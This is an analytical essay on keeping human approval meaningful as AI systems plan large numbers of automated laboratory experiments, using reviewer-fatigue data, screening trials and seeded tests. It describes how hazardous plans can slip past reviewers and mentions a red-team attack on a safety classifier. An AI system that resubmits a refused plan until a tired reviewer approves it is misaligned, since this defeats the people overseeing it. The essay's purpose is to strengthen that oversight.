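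People made the decisions that the plates depended on. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told R&D World that people had chosen the objective. People also set the experimental constraints, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots. When GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new ingredients, the team bought those it could get and added them to the list. This was probably the project's closest thing to a safety approval, because GPT-5 could then put a new ingredient into any mixture the program allowed.

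Two of the 480 plates had basic design faults, which Smith and colleagues say they discovered after running them. On one plate, GPT-5 changed the volume of a required ingredient to make room for others, and the wells ended up with too much liquid. On the other, it made a unit conversion error that left every well with only two sugars and no way to make protein.

Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* seems to describe the overfilled plate, but with a different order of events. In its account, GPT-5 had set the amount of water to a negative number, and technicians noticed this but ran the experiment anyway with a slightly larger total volume. That was reasonable for 20-microlitre drops that might at worst fail to glow, but it would be a bad habit in a laboratory where the volume limit prevents accidents. At a chemical plant, a similar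 adjustment might count as a change needing its own review.

### What people approve in other laboratories

In other projects, a single approval covered anything from one operation to thousands of reactions. At the small end, *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes an agent that runs laboratory equipment. The agent can read data freely but needs explicit approval for every operation that changes something. Permission prompts in coding agents work in nearly the same way.

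In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tried a single approval for a whole campaign of measurements. People at the University of Toronto prepared 28 small reactions, and an agent decided the order in which an instrument would analyse them. The agent first drafted limits on the method, the sample volume, the number of measurements and the samples it could use. A researcher approved these limits once and separately switched the agent on. At one point, the agent submitted 13 samples over almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

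Software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, for reasons such as a full queue or a duplicate request. These checks controlled access to the instrument but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, did not assess whether an experiment was hazardous.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign's record without another approval. The campaign used only 20 measurements, and ten more measurements of existing samples would have been harmless. But the longer an approval lasts, the more likely people are to want to change what it covers, and a system that makes this difficult gives them a reason to bypass it.

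OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-5.4 and an AI system from the company Molecule.one generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists read the few at the top and picked four. Molecule.one's automated laboratory ran 10,080 reactions for one of these, in two cycles. The chemists also reviewed the experimental plans and made small corrections. The largest was to rule out a solvent they worried might react with some of the other chemicals. OpenAI doesn't say whether they feared an accident or a spoiled result, but a safety reviewer has to notice the same kind of problem.

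*惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes similar choices in a Google project. An AI system produced 272 candidate recipes for a material, and researchers chose from the highest-ranked ones and improved them over 25 rounds of experiments. One instruction can also start a long series of runs. In a hackathon project described in *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), someone told an agent to optimise the accuracy of a liquid-handling robot in 60 trials, and the agent set them all up.

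| Project | What people approved | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| *From Prompts to Protocols* | Each operation that changes something | One operation |
| *From Knowledge to Action* | One instruction | 60 trials |
| Liu and colleagues | One set of limits | Up to 20 measurements, later up to 30 |
| OpenAI and Molecule.one | Four proposals, then their plans | 10,080 reactions for one proposal |
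| Smith and colleagues | The goal, ingredients and constraints | 480 plates |

Some laboratories bring people in later. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a simulation that would block dangerous combinations and robot collisions before a run. Scientists would then study a reconstruction of the run, with video. Their review could stop them from repeating a mistake, but it would come too late to prevent the first one. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher and that its robots alert a graduate student when a rack jams or a sample spills. A dangerous experiment may not set off such an alert until it goes wrong.

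Existing law mostly requires approval at a level above the individual plate. Under the NIH guidelines, a genetic experiment's biological risk determines whether a biosafety committee must approve it in advance, regardless of who or what designed it. Whether OSHA's management-of-change rule applies depends on the quantity of hazardous chemicals at a site, and at 20 microlitres per well, all 580 Ginkgo plates would hold less than five litres in total. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* reports that the European Union's Machinery Regulation will start covering AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027. That regulation concerns the safety of the machine, and a safe robot can still mix the wrong chemicals. A laboratory that wants someone to sign off on each plate or round may therefore have to write that rule itself.

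### How the unit of approval changes the load

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each approval, the work in the Ginkgo project depends almost entirely on what one approval covers.

| One signature covers | Signatures | Total reading time | Reading time per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixture | 36,000 | 3,000 hours | 5 minutes |
| One plate | 580 | 48 hours | 5 seconds |
| One round | 6 | 30 minutes | 0.05 seconds |

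Reading every mixture would have kept three people busy full time for the six months, while reading every plate would have taken one person about two hours a week. A manager could truthfully say that a person had approved every experiment after either of these reviews, or after one that involved only half an hour of reading in total.

The last column makes larger units look worse than they are, because the mixtures on a plate drew on the same list of ingredients in tiny volumes. A reviewer who had studied that list might learn little from the 400th mixture. Reviewing a whole round in half a day could be better than glancing at each of its plates. Five minutes is also an arbitrary figure. Problems arise when laboratories enlarge the unit but keep the reading time that suited a smaller one. A research ethics board in 1998 had less than two minutes per agenda item, and each item was usually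 only a single study, amendment or report.

The number of approvals in the Toronto campaign also depended on which actions required one. The agent made 465 tool calls, many of which probably only read data, and submitted 31 measurements, 11 of them before the campaign began. At 12 seconds per approval, roughly what people took in one of Yan's tests, approving every tool call would have taken about an hour and a half, while approving only the measurements would have taken six minutes. The actual rule required one decision.

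Larger units also change how often a request contains something unsafe. Suppose five of every 1,000 plates are hazardous and they turn up at random. A reviewer who signs one plate at a time sees a hazardous request once in 200. A reviewer who signs 100 plates at a time has a 39 percent chance of finding at least one hazardous plate in each request:

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

Research on rare targets suggests that people look harder when four requests in ten contain a problem. But this reviewer has to find one bad plate among 100, so bad plates are still rare within the request. If the hazards aren't random, one faulty conversion could affect 50 plates in the same round, leaving most rounds clean and one full of mistakes.

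In one respect, rubber-stamping is easier to spot when requests are big. A reviewer who approves 97 percent of single plates could be stopping every hazardous one. But 39 percent of these 100-plate requests contain a hazard, so a reviewer who rejects only 3 percent of them can be stopping at most 8 percent of the hazardous requests. In practice nobody would know how common hazards are, so an approval log would rarely show rubber-stamping this clearly.

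Bundling is riskier when the jobs differ, as they did on the refinery permit at Deer Park. An AI-planned campaign could carry the same risk if a few plates used a new ingredient or a higher temperature while the reviewer focused on what the plates had in common.

### Five hazardous requests in 1,000

Suppose a laboratory's reviewer receives 1,000 requests, five of them hazardous. The table shows what would happen at three detection rates. The 90 percent rate assumes a careful reviewer with enough time. The other two come from Anthropic's test of 1,053 people approving coding commands, not laboratory experiments.

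| Detection rate | Basis | Hazardous requests stopped | Hazardous requests approved | Chance of stopping none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Assumed | 4.5 | 0.5 | Almost zero |
| 17% | Coding, early in a session | 0.85 | 4.15 | 39% |
| 5% | Coding, after 50 or more prompts | 0.25 | 4.75 | 77% |

These are averages, and even the careful reviewer has a 41 percent chance of approving at least one of the five unsafe requests. If each reviewer also refused 20 safe requests, all three would have approval rates between 97.5 and 98 percent, so those rates would give their manager little reason to prefer one reviewer to another.

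The prevalence is made up as well. It happens to be close to the 0.4 percent of Ginkgo plates that turned out to be flawed, but neither of those two plates was dangerous, and two cases are too few for a good estimate. The underlying rate of flawed plates could be anywhere from about one in 2,000 to one in 70. A laboratory that makes harmless proteins may get almost no hazardous requests, and one that explores new reactive compounds may get many more than five. The number of accidents would also depend on the safeguards that remain after approval, such as fume hoods, small volumes and automatic shut-offs.

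More requests can mean more hazardous approvals even if reviewers don't get any worse. If a laboratory goes from 1,000 requests a year to 20,000 and the hazardous share stays at 0.5 percent, a reviewer who stops 90 percent of hazardous requests will approve ten a year instead of one every two years. To keep approving only one every two years, the reviewer would have to stop 99.5 percent.

### Why laboratory reviewers might do better than coders

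A chemist usually knows a lot about the reaction under review. Anthropic's testers were professionals, but they were working on someone else's task and had nothing of their own at risk. The chemists at Molecule.one, who noticed a doubtful solvent in a capable AI system's plan, had four proposals to consider and a three-month project, and their names would be on the result. I would be surprised if people in that position caught only one hazard in seven.

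Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers, however. Patent examiners are specialists too, and they granted weaker patents when they had less time. Radiologists miss a larger share of cases when disease is rare. Expert reviewers probably start with a much higher detection rate than the coding testers did, but that rate may still fall as the queue grows.

Laboratory requests also arrive more slowly than coding prompts. A total of 480 plates over six months is about four per working day, while coding testers could see 50 prompts in one session. But four reviews can still fill a working day if each takes two hours.

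The designs came in rounds, so the reviewer's workload would have peaked well above the daily average. The last round had 128 plates, which would take almost 11 hours to read at five minutes each. According to Scientific American, GPT-5 needed only about an hour to process a round of data and propose new experiments. The reviewer would therefore have been the slowest part of the planning, but perhaps not of the whole cycle, because the reactions ran for most of a day. A laboratory could also start the first plates while the reviewer read the rest.

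Another advantage is that results come back quickly. A chemist who approves a bad plate may know within two days, rather than after 12 years as at Williams. But laboratory reviewers mostly learn whether an experiment worked. A plate with a hazardous mixture that happens not to react will look like any other success or failure. And reviewers who see hundreds of safe results in a row mainly learn that hazards are rare, which tends to make people more reluctant to object.

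### Why they might do worse

When a tired colleague writes a request badly, the bad writing warns the reviewer to read carefully. AI-written plans lack this warning because AI systems write clearly and confidently whether or not the chemistry is safe. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for automated laboratories, uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" to describe how a model can produce a correctly formatted procedure that would be dangerous to carry out.

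The Ginkgo project provides a little evidence that persuasive plans aren't always better. A second language model critiqued and scored GPT-5's designs and the reasons given for them, but its scores did not obviously match how well the designs worked, and some of the best mixtures came from low-scoring designs. The project concerned cheap protein, not safety, and a human expert might have judged the designs better. But a reviewer who relies on the explanation attached to a plan could be relying on weak evidence of the plan's quality.

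Most of the plans will also be sound, which encourages people to check them less. Screening software removes the obvious problems first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. If 20 of 1,000 plans are hazardous and a program blocks the 15 most obvious, the reviewer receives 985 plans, five of them subtly hazardous. In Anthropic's test, people stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed.

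A human engineer whose plan is refused has to spend time revising it, and may give up or think harder before submitting another. An AI system can resubmit within minutes. Suppose it resubmits a hazardous plan without fixing the hazard, and the reviewer has a 90 percent chance of catching it each time. If the attempts are independent, the plan is more likely than not to be approved by the seventh, because the chance of the reviewer catching the hazard all seven times is $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$.

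Real attempts aren't independent. A reviewer would probably recognise the same plan on its third appearance, and an agent given a good explanation may correct the problem. In Toronto the software gave a reason for every refusal, and the agent changed its approach. The software also blocked three repeated identical calls. A plan would be harder to recognise if it came back reworded or went to a different reviewer.

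A hazard may also come from combining two steps that are each routine. A list of 20 ingredients contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the risk can also depend on order, temperature and quantity. People who approve ingredients one at a time make 20 easy decisions and may never consider most of the pairs. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study had similar trouble with permitted actions that added up to a forbidden one, and they did much better when the display showed the consequences.

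A computer is better suited than a person to checking 1,140 combinations against a table of known reactions. But it can't look up a combination that nobody has recorded, and an AI system set to explore will sometimes propose one.

The plan a person reads may differ from the instructions that run. Ginkgo avoided part of this problem by having its staff write the robots' protocols, but one plate still failed because of a mistake in GPT-5's code. In one of Google's experiments, according to 机器之心, the AI system went from reasoning to machine code for a furnace in a few minutes, without a written plan for scientists to study first. In August 2026, when Anthropic announced a standard for connecting AI agents to equipment, it described how its model Claude learned to align a laser by trial and error. Claude then wrote a script that does the whole alignment as a single command, so someone asked to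 approve that command later would see only one line.

The standard lets a device's driver, the software that controls it, enforce safety limits, which would hold no matter how little the reviewer saw. A speed limit on a robot arm can prevent a collision, but it doesn't restrict what is in the tube the arm is carrying.

The condition of the equipment also matters, and even a perfect plan won't show it. When Google's researchers tried to repeat their successful recipe, it worked only 11.5 percent of the time at first, mainly because air was leaking into the equipment. After they replaced the seals and cleaned the tubes, the recipe worked 68 percent of the time. That leak only spoiled experiments, but at the Torrance refinery, managers didn't check whether a worn valve still held before approving a procedure that had worked three years earlier.

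In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 improved a method of copying DNA. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that human scientists carried out its protocols and gave it the results. Someone doing the work by hand reads every step and can stop if a tube gets hot. In Ginkgo's automated laboratory, people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials, so they had fewer chances to notice a mistake that the approval had missed.

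A cloud laboratory also separates the person who knows the purpose of an experiment from the people who run it. Since March 2026, outside researchers have been able to send experiments to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory for as little as $39 a run. The customer may approve a plan assuming that the laboratory would refuse anything dangerous, while the laboratory's staff may accept it assuming that the customer has read it. Two such approvals could catch fewer problems than one careful review.

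These arguments suggest different answers for different kinds of approval. A chemist choosing four proposals and reading their plans probably does far better than the coding testers, because the queue is short and the decisions resemble ordinary scientific work. Someone who has to click "approve" for every robot operation could easily fall in the range of 5 to 17 percent. Reading plates one after another is somewhere between these two cases and is the hardest to predict.

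### Predictions that could turn out to be wrong

If overload affects laboratory approvals as it seems to affect others, several things should happen as AI-planned requests increase faster than reviewers' hours.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers spend less time on each plate | Time per plate holds steady while robots wait or laboratories hire reviewers |
| One signature covers more plates | The number of plates per signature stays the same |
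| More runs go ahead under an earlier approval | The share of runs with a new approval stays the same |
| Reviewers ask for fewer changes per plate | They ask for as many as before, or more |
| Their comments shift from hazards to layout and volumes | The share of comments about hazards stays the same |

Reviewers who get more requests but no more hours must either hurry or let the queue grow. The prediction is that most laboratories will rush, bundle or reuse approvals rather than let expensive robots stand idle. This isn't inevitable, since the overloaded ethics board appears to have let its queue grow during the pandemic. A laboratory that works with dangerous materials may also have more to lose from an accident than from a week of idle machines.

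Some of these changes could have innocent causes. Reviewers get faster with practice, and AI systems keep improving, so fewer requests for changes may only mean that the plans are better. The same uncertainty applies to the reviews of AI-written code that Yu and colleagues studied. But better plans would not explain a decline within a single round. If a reviewer reads a round's 128 plates in random order, the late ones should on average be as good as the early ones. A steep fall in reading time or requested changes towards the end would suggest that the reviewer was tired or short of time, although reading time could also fall partly because the reviewer had become familiar with that round's ingredients.

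Automated laboratories are good places to look for review fatigue and rubber-stamping. Liu and colleagues could reconstruct, to the minute, when the researcher sent each message and when the software refused each request. A chemical plant that passes a paper folder from desk to desk has no comparable record.

I trust the prediction about comments least. It is based on ethics boards that spent much of their meetings on the wording of consent forms. In an AI-run laboratory, software already checks layout and volumes, which could leave reviewers with nothing easy to comment on. They might then concentrate on the hazards or stop commenting.

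Any of the first four predictions could also come true without making a laboratory less safe. If 100 plates share one list of well-understood ingredients, reading them faster or signing them together may add no risk. It becomes dangerous when reviewers read a plate with a new ingredient just as quickly.

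## Which measures keep approval meaningful at high volume?

### Sorting by risk

One remedy is to give changes that introduce something new more review time than those that repeat familiar work. A person or a program sorts requests by risk as they arrive. Low-risk requests get a light review or none, and reviewers spend the time this saves on the rest. Ethics boards do this when they send minimal-risk studies to a single member.

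The best evidence for sorting comes from breast cancer screening, where many programmes have two radiologists read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to double reading or to a system in which an AI program sorted the scans. The program sent about 90 percent of scans to a single radiologist (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*), and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*).

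| | AI sorting | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that surfaced after a clear scan, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The program also helped radiologists detect cancers in the scans they read, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from sorting. Because a radiologist still read every scan, the trial supports light review of low-risk cases, but not skipping review.

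*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* uses 99,489 Norwegian scans to estimate what would have happened if radiologists had skipped those with the lowest AI scores. They would have had 55 percent fewer scans to read, but the unread scans would have included 15 of the 688 cancers that screening found. That is about one cancer in every 3,700 unread scans, so someone who checked 100 of them at random would have had less than a 3 percent chance of finding one.

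A laboratory would probably sort experiments by risk less accurately than a cancer screening programme sorts scans. Screening programmes can learn within two years which women had cancer, but a laboratory may have very few known hazards to learn from. If the person who wants to run the experiment also fills in the risk form, they have a reason to call it low-risk.

### Automated screening first

A program that screens requests before people see them can make hazardous requests rarer or more common in the reviewer's queue. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are hazardous.

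| | Requests people see | Hazardous ones among them | Hazardous ones cleared unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 0 |
| Program blocks 15 obvious hazards | 985 | 5 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Program clears 800 requests, 2 of them wrongly | 200 | 18 (9%) | 2 |

Blocking obvious hazards is worthwhile, but it leaves reviewers with almost as much to read and makes hazards rarer among the remaining requests. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Clearing safe requests gives reviewers five times as long for each remaining request and raises the share that are hazardous to nearly one in ten.

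In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists reread 758 old scans, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists' readings changed greatly when cancers became common.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Re-reading, half the scans showing cancer | 81% | 67% |
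| The same, with an AI program's verdict on screen | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancers were common and became readier to flag a scan. They don't seem to have become better at recognising cancer. By the textbook signal detection model, they were worse than the original readers at telling scans with cancer from scans without it, perhaps because they couldn't see earlier scans or medical histories. A laboratory whose program sends reviewers only suspicious plans should therefore expect them to catch more hazards and also refuse more safe plans.

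Showing the radiologists the program's verdict led them to clear more healthy women, but they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found only 16 they had missed. A laboratory could have reviewers record a decision before they see the verdict. This would take longer, since the radiologists needed 21 seconds per scan without the verdict and 13 with it.

Sometimes the program is the better reviewer, as in Anthropic's test, where the classifier stopped 89 percent of dangerous commands. It can still have a weakness that affects every request in the same way. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, looked for such weaknesses by attacking the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent after it fixed the weaknesses Apollo found.

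Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This is a sensible use of human attention, because a session with many blocked actions is more likely than most to contain another dangerous one. A laboratory could likewise require manual approval for an AI system whose plans keep failing the automatic checks.

### Fewer, larger decisions

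Reviewers can also sign once for a whole campaign instead of once per plate. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, which is weak evidence that larger decisions get more thought. But an unusual job may then get no more attention than the ordinary ones around it, as on the Deer Park permit for 15 blinds.

A bundle is safer if it separates what the jobs share from how some of them differ. Suppose 94 of 100 plates use the same approved ingredients and six add something new. A reviewer with two hours would do better to spend one hour on the shared ingredients and ten minutes on each of the six exceptions than 72 seconds on every plate. A program can find the exceptions by comparing ingredient lists, temperatures and volumes.

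However, the comparison finds only the kinds of differences someone chose to check for. If two plates add the same ingredients in a different order, and the order matters, a comparison of ingredient lists will show no difference. Choosing what to compare is a safety decision about every later bundle, so that choice deserves its own careful review.

### Limits on inflow

Academic conferences are trying to limit submissions directly. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five papers for 2027, after receiving about 800 papers in each of the previous two years. It also made submissions public, with the authors' names on them, and requires every listed author to be human. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that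 a flood of submissions would make meaningful discussion impossible.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The STOC committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new policies. The public list showed 1,665 in November 2026. The per-author limits may still have helped, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them, but the total can still grow if more people submit. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 at the old volume, though outside reviewers can take some of those papers.

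The video seems more promising than the limit of five because it requires some effort from the author for each submission. It is also quick to check. Watching all 1,665 videos would take about 700 hours, or seven per committee member, and reviewers don't have to watch them. A good talk shows that the author understands the argument, but the argument may still be wrong. The committee calls these policies experiments, and their effect on the quality of decisions is unknown.

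The machine-learning conference ICLR set a looser limit of 20 papers per author. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had submitted more than that the year before, so the limit could hardly have reduced the total much. According to STOC, ICLR's submissions tripled to 60,000.

ICLR's other rule ties submissions to the supply of reviewers. A researcher may submit only one paper that lists no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20 percent of the previous year's papers had no qualified author. ICLR acknowledges that qualified researchers might now agree to be listed as authors on papers they didn't work on. CVPR, a computer vision conference, has a similar rule in its *2027 Author Guidelines*.

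A limit per author wouldn't work for AI-planned experiments if a laboratory could start another copy of the AI system. A better rule would limit a team's runs by the hours of qualified review the team can supply, and require a person on the team to explain each campaign without reading from the AI's text. Teams could still name a reviewer who doesn't review the runs. A limit at a chemical plant carries a worse risk, because engineers who can't file a change request may make the change without approval.

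### Letting work wait

Under a waiting rule, no experiment starts until someone has reviewed it, and the laboratory stops accepting requests when the queue is full. A team with 40 review hours a week that spends two hours on each request might set the limit at 40 requests, or two weeks of work. If robots then sit idle, managers can see how much robot time is lost to the shortage of reviewers and decide whether to hire more.

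The evidence for this rule is indirect, because no study described here compared reviewers who let work wait with reviewers who hurried. Patent examiners with more time granted fewer weak patents, so protecting review time should protect the quality of decisions.

Waiting can also be dangerous. A request to replace a worn valve may sit behind 39 requests for minor improvements, so the queue needs a fast lane for urgent safety work. People will be tempted to use that lane for other things, as staff at the Irving refinery did when they called ordinary changes emergencies. One safeguard is to allow each department a small number of urgent requests a month and check afterwards whether they were urgent. Managers may also override the rule when an idle machine becomes expensive. Requiring them to sign each override by name at least creates a record of who made the decision.

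### More reviewers, and how they sign

Adding reviewers helps most when the main problem is a shortage of time and qualified people are available. A fast-growing field may not have enough of these people. ICLR notes that newcomers to machine learning can outnumber the experts able to judge their work, and that beginners may miss common mistakes in experimental design.

Whether reviewers see each other's decisions also matters, since the last to sign a form may rely on the earlier signatures. Independent reviewers decide separately and then compare answers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this process in German breast screening, where two radiologists read each scan independently and a conference may follow.

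Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used Swedish scans from 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women. In the original screening, at least one of two radiologists flagged 241 of the women with cancer and 17 of the healthy women. Two radiologists then discussed each flagged scan and dropped 11 of the 17 false alarms, but also 9 of the 241 cancers. Because a discussion can dismiss a correct objection, a laboratory might want a written reason whenever a group overrules an objection.

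Pairing searchers didn't help them find rare targets in the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites another study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI program found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists.

Having reviewers with different expertise may matter more than the number of signatures. Suppose a plan has five chemical hazards and five electrical ones, and a specialist catches 80 percent of hazards in their own field and none in the other. Two chemists working independently would catch 4.8 of the ten on average, while a chemist and an electrician would catch eight.

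### Seeded tests

A laboratory can't know whether any of these measures works unless it checks how often its reviewers catch hazards. The most direct way is a seeded test like GAO's fictitious medical device. Many airports run such tests routinely.

Airports use threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to an x-ray of a real bag. The screener should flag it, and then learns it was a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of these images on average. Earlier studies found about 80 to 90 percent. Under European rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

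These rates may be too high, because some fakes are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. By their ratings, 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much less common when the system put the threat inside a bag rather than among loose items in a tray.

Screeners have done much worse in undercover tests with real objects. Good Morning America cites a 2015 report that American screeners failed to stop inspectors carrying weapons or explosive materials 95 percent of the time. That figure covers the whole checkpoint in another country, so it isn't directly comparable with 88 percent. But it is a good reason not to treat a high score on projected images as proof that a checkpoint is secure.

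Undercover tests can also give scores that are too high. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, had local officials test their own airports. Many struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse. The gap later narrowed, which TSA attributed to better communication with the local officials. A laboratory should likewise have an outsider write and submit its test requests.

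Seeded tests may also make reviewers better at finding real hazards. In the experiments on probe trials, students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and researchers mixed 50 test displays with feedback into 150 ordinary ones. In one experiment, students found 76 percent of the targets in the ordinary displays, compared with 68 percent without the tests. In another, every test showed the same letter, and students got no better at finding the other one. If a laboratory tested only for explosive mixtures, its reviewers therefore probably wouldn't get better at spotting toxic gases. Tests made up a quarter of the displays, and at that rate a project with 480 real plates would need 160 fake ones.

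A hazardous test plan must never reach a robot, even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic avoided this risk by changing only the text that testers saw. A laboratory similarly needs to keep test plans separate from its robots, with a block that works even if nobody remembers which plans are fake.

### How many tests are enough?

A detection rate from a few tests is very uncertain. If a reviewer catches $k$ of $n$ seeded hazards, the estimated rate is $\hat d = k/n$, and an approximate 95 percent interval is

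$$\hat d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n}}$$

For 10 caught out of 20, this gives 28 to 72 percent. The table uses a slightly more accurate method, which gives 30 to 70 percent.

| Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 25 of 50 | 37% to 63% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 200 of 400 | 45% to 55% |

A laboratory that plants a test hazard in one request in 50 gets only 20 tests from 1,000 requests. It may therefore take a year to learn that its reviewers catch between a third and two-thirds of the hazards. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 could be missing about one hazard in seven.

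Changes in a reviewer's performance are even harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall from 50 to 30 percent, a laboratory would need about 93 tests before the fall and 93 after it. Combining results from several reviewers makes this feasible, but one person who approves everything can then go unnoticed in the average.

Managers also need to know how many safe requests each reviewer refuses, because someone who refuses everything will catch every seeded hazard.

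### Re-reading approved requests

Seeded tests cover only hazards that somebody thought of. To find others, an expert with plenty of time can re-read a random sample of approved requests without knowing who approved them. However, real hazards may be too rare to appear in the sample. If 0.5 percent of approved requests are hazardous, a sample of 200 has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

The sample can include more requests from the riskier groups, provided that the analyst corrects for this when estimating the overall rate.

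The two methods are more useful together. Let $r$ be the share of approved requests that turn out to be hazardous on re-reading, $A$ the approval rate and $d$ the detection rate from seeded tests. The share of all requests that were hazardous is then

$$p = \frac{rA}{1-d}$$

If re-reading finds that 1 percent of approved requests are hazardous, and reviewers approve 97 percent of requests and catch half of the seeded hazards, then about 1.9 percent of all requests were hazardous. This estimate assumes that the seeded hazards are as hard to find as real ones and that the expert misses nothing. If the expert misses some, both $r$ and $p$ will be too low.

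### What the log can show

Other indicators cost almost nothing to collect, because the approval system already records the times.

| Indicator | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request | Long plans approved in seconds | A file that sits open while nobody reads it |
| Age of the backlog | The oldest requests keep getting older | Files that staff closed without finishing the work |
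| Share approved after the fact | Work starts before the approval date | Changes that nobody submitted |

Average review time can hide rubber-stamping. If a reviewer spends two hours on each of 50 plans and ten seconds on each of another 50, the average is about an hour. The share of plans that got less than, say, five minutes is more informative. A team that does the easy requests first can shrink its backlog while the hard ones wait for years, so managers should look at the age of the oldest requests as well as the size of the backlog.

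Approval after the fact is the easiest of these to interpret. At Williams, two dates were enough to show that the review began after the restart. An automated laboratory could make the same comparison for every run.

### When the indicator becomes the target

After the Williams explosion, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the plant measure whether every change that needed a management-of-change review got one, and how good and complete those reviews were. The recommendation also covered pre-startup reviews, operating procedures and whether staff finished follow-up actions on time. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017), Williams replied in April 2017 that it had introduced twenty metrics and supplied sample reports from its software. The Board closed the recommendation that June as "Acceptable Action", based on what Williams had submitted.

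Williams set up a measurement programme, but the Board's summary doesn't list the twenty metrics or give any results, so it doesn't show that the reviews improved. Completeness is also much easier to measure than quality.

The Board made a related recommendation to PEMEX Deer Park in February 2026. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2026) calls for performance metrics, methods to make sure staff can follow the permit procedures, and regular audits. The recommendation was still open when the Board issued that summary.

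Managers can make reviews worse by rewarding the wrong metric. Suppose a plant gets 60 change requests in a month, 3 percent of them hazardous, and tells its reviewers to clear the backlog. One team spends two hours on each request and catches 90 percent of the hazardous requests it reviews. Another spends five minutes on each and approves everything.

| | Careful team | Rubber-stamping team |
|---|---|---|
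| Requests decided | 20 | 60 |
| Backlog at the end of the month | 40 | 0 |
| Hours spent | 40 | 5 |
| Hazardous requests approved, on average | 0.06 | 1.8 |

The rubber-stamping team meets the target in an eighth of the time. The careful team does better only in the last row, which the plant can measure only by testing. If the manager moves the careful team's budget to the rubber-stamping team, approvals will get faster, and the plant may not find out what it has lost until there is an accident.

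A seeded test would reveal the difference, since the careful team would catch about nine of ten known hazards and the other team none. But a bonus for high scores would encourage reviewers to learn what the planted hazards look like and managers to choose easy ones, so whoever runs the tests should have nothing to gain from a good result.
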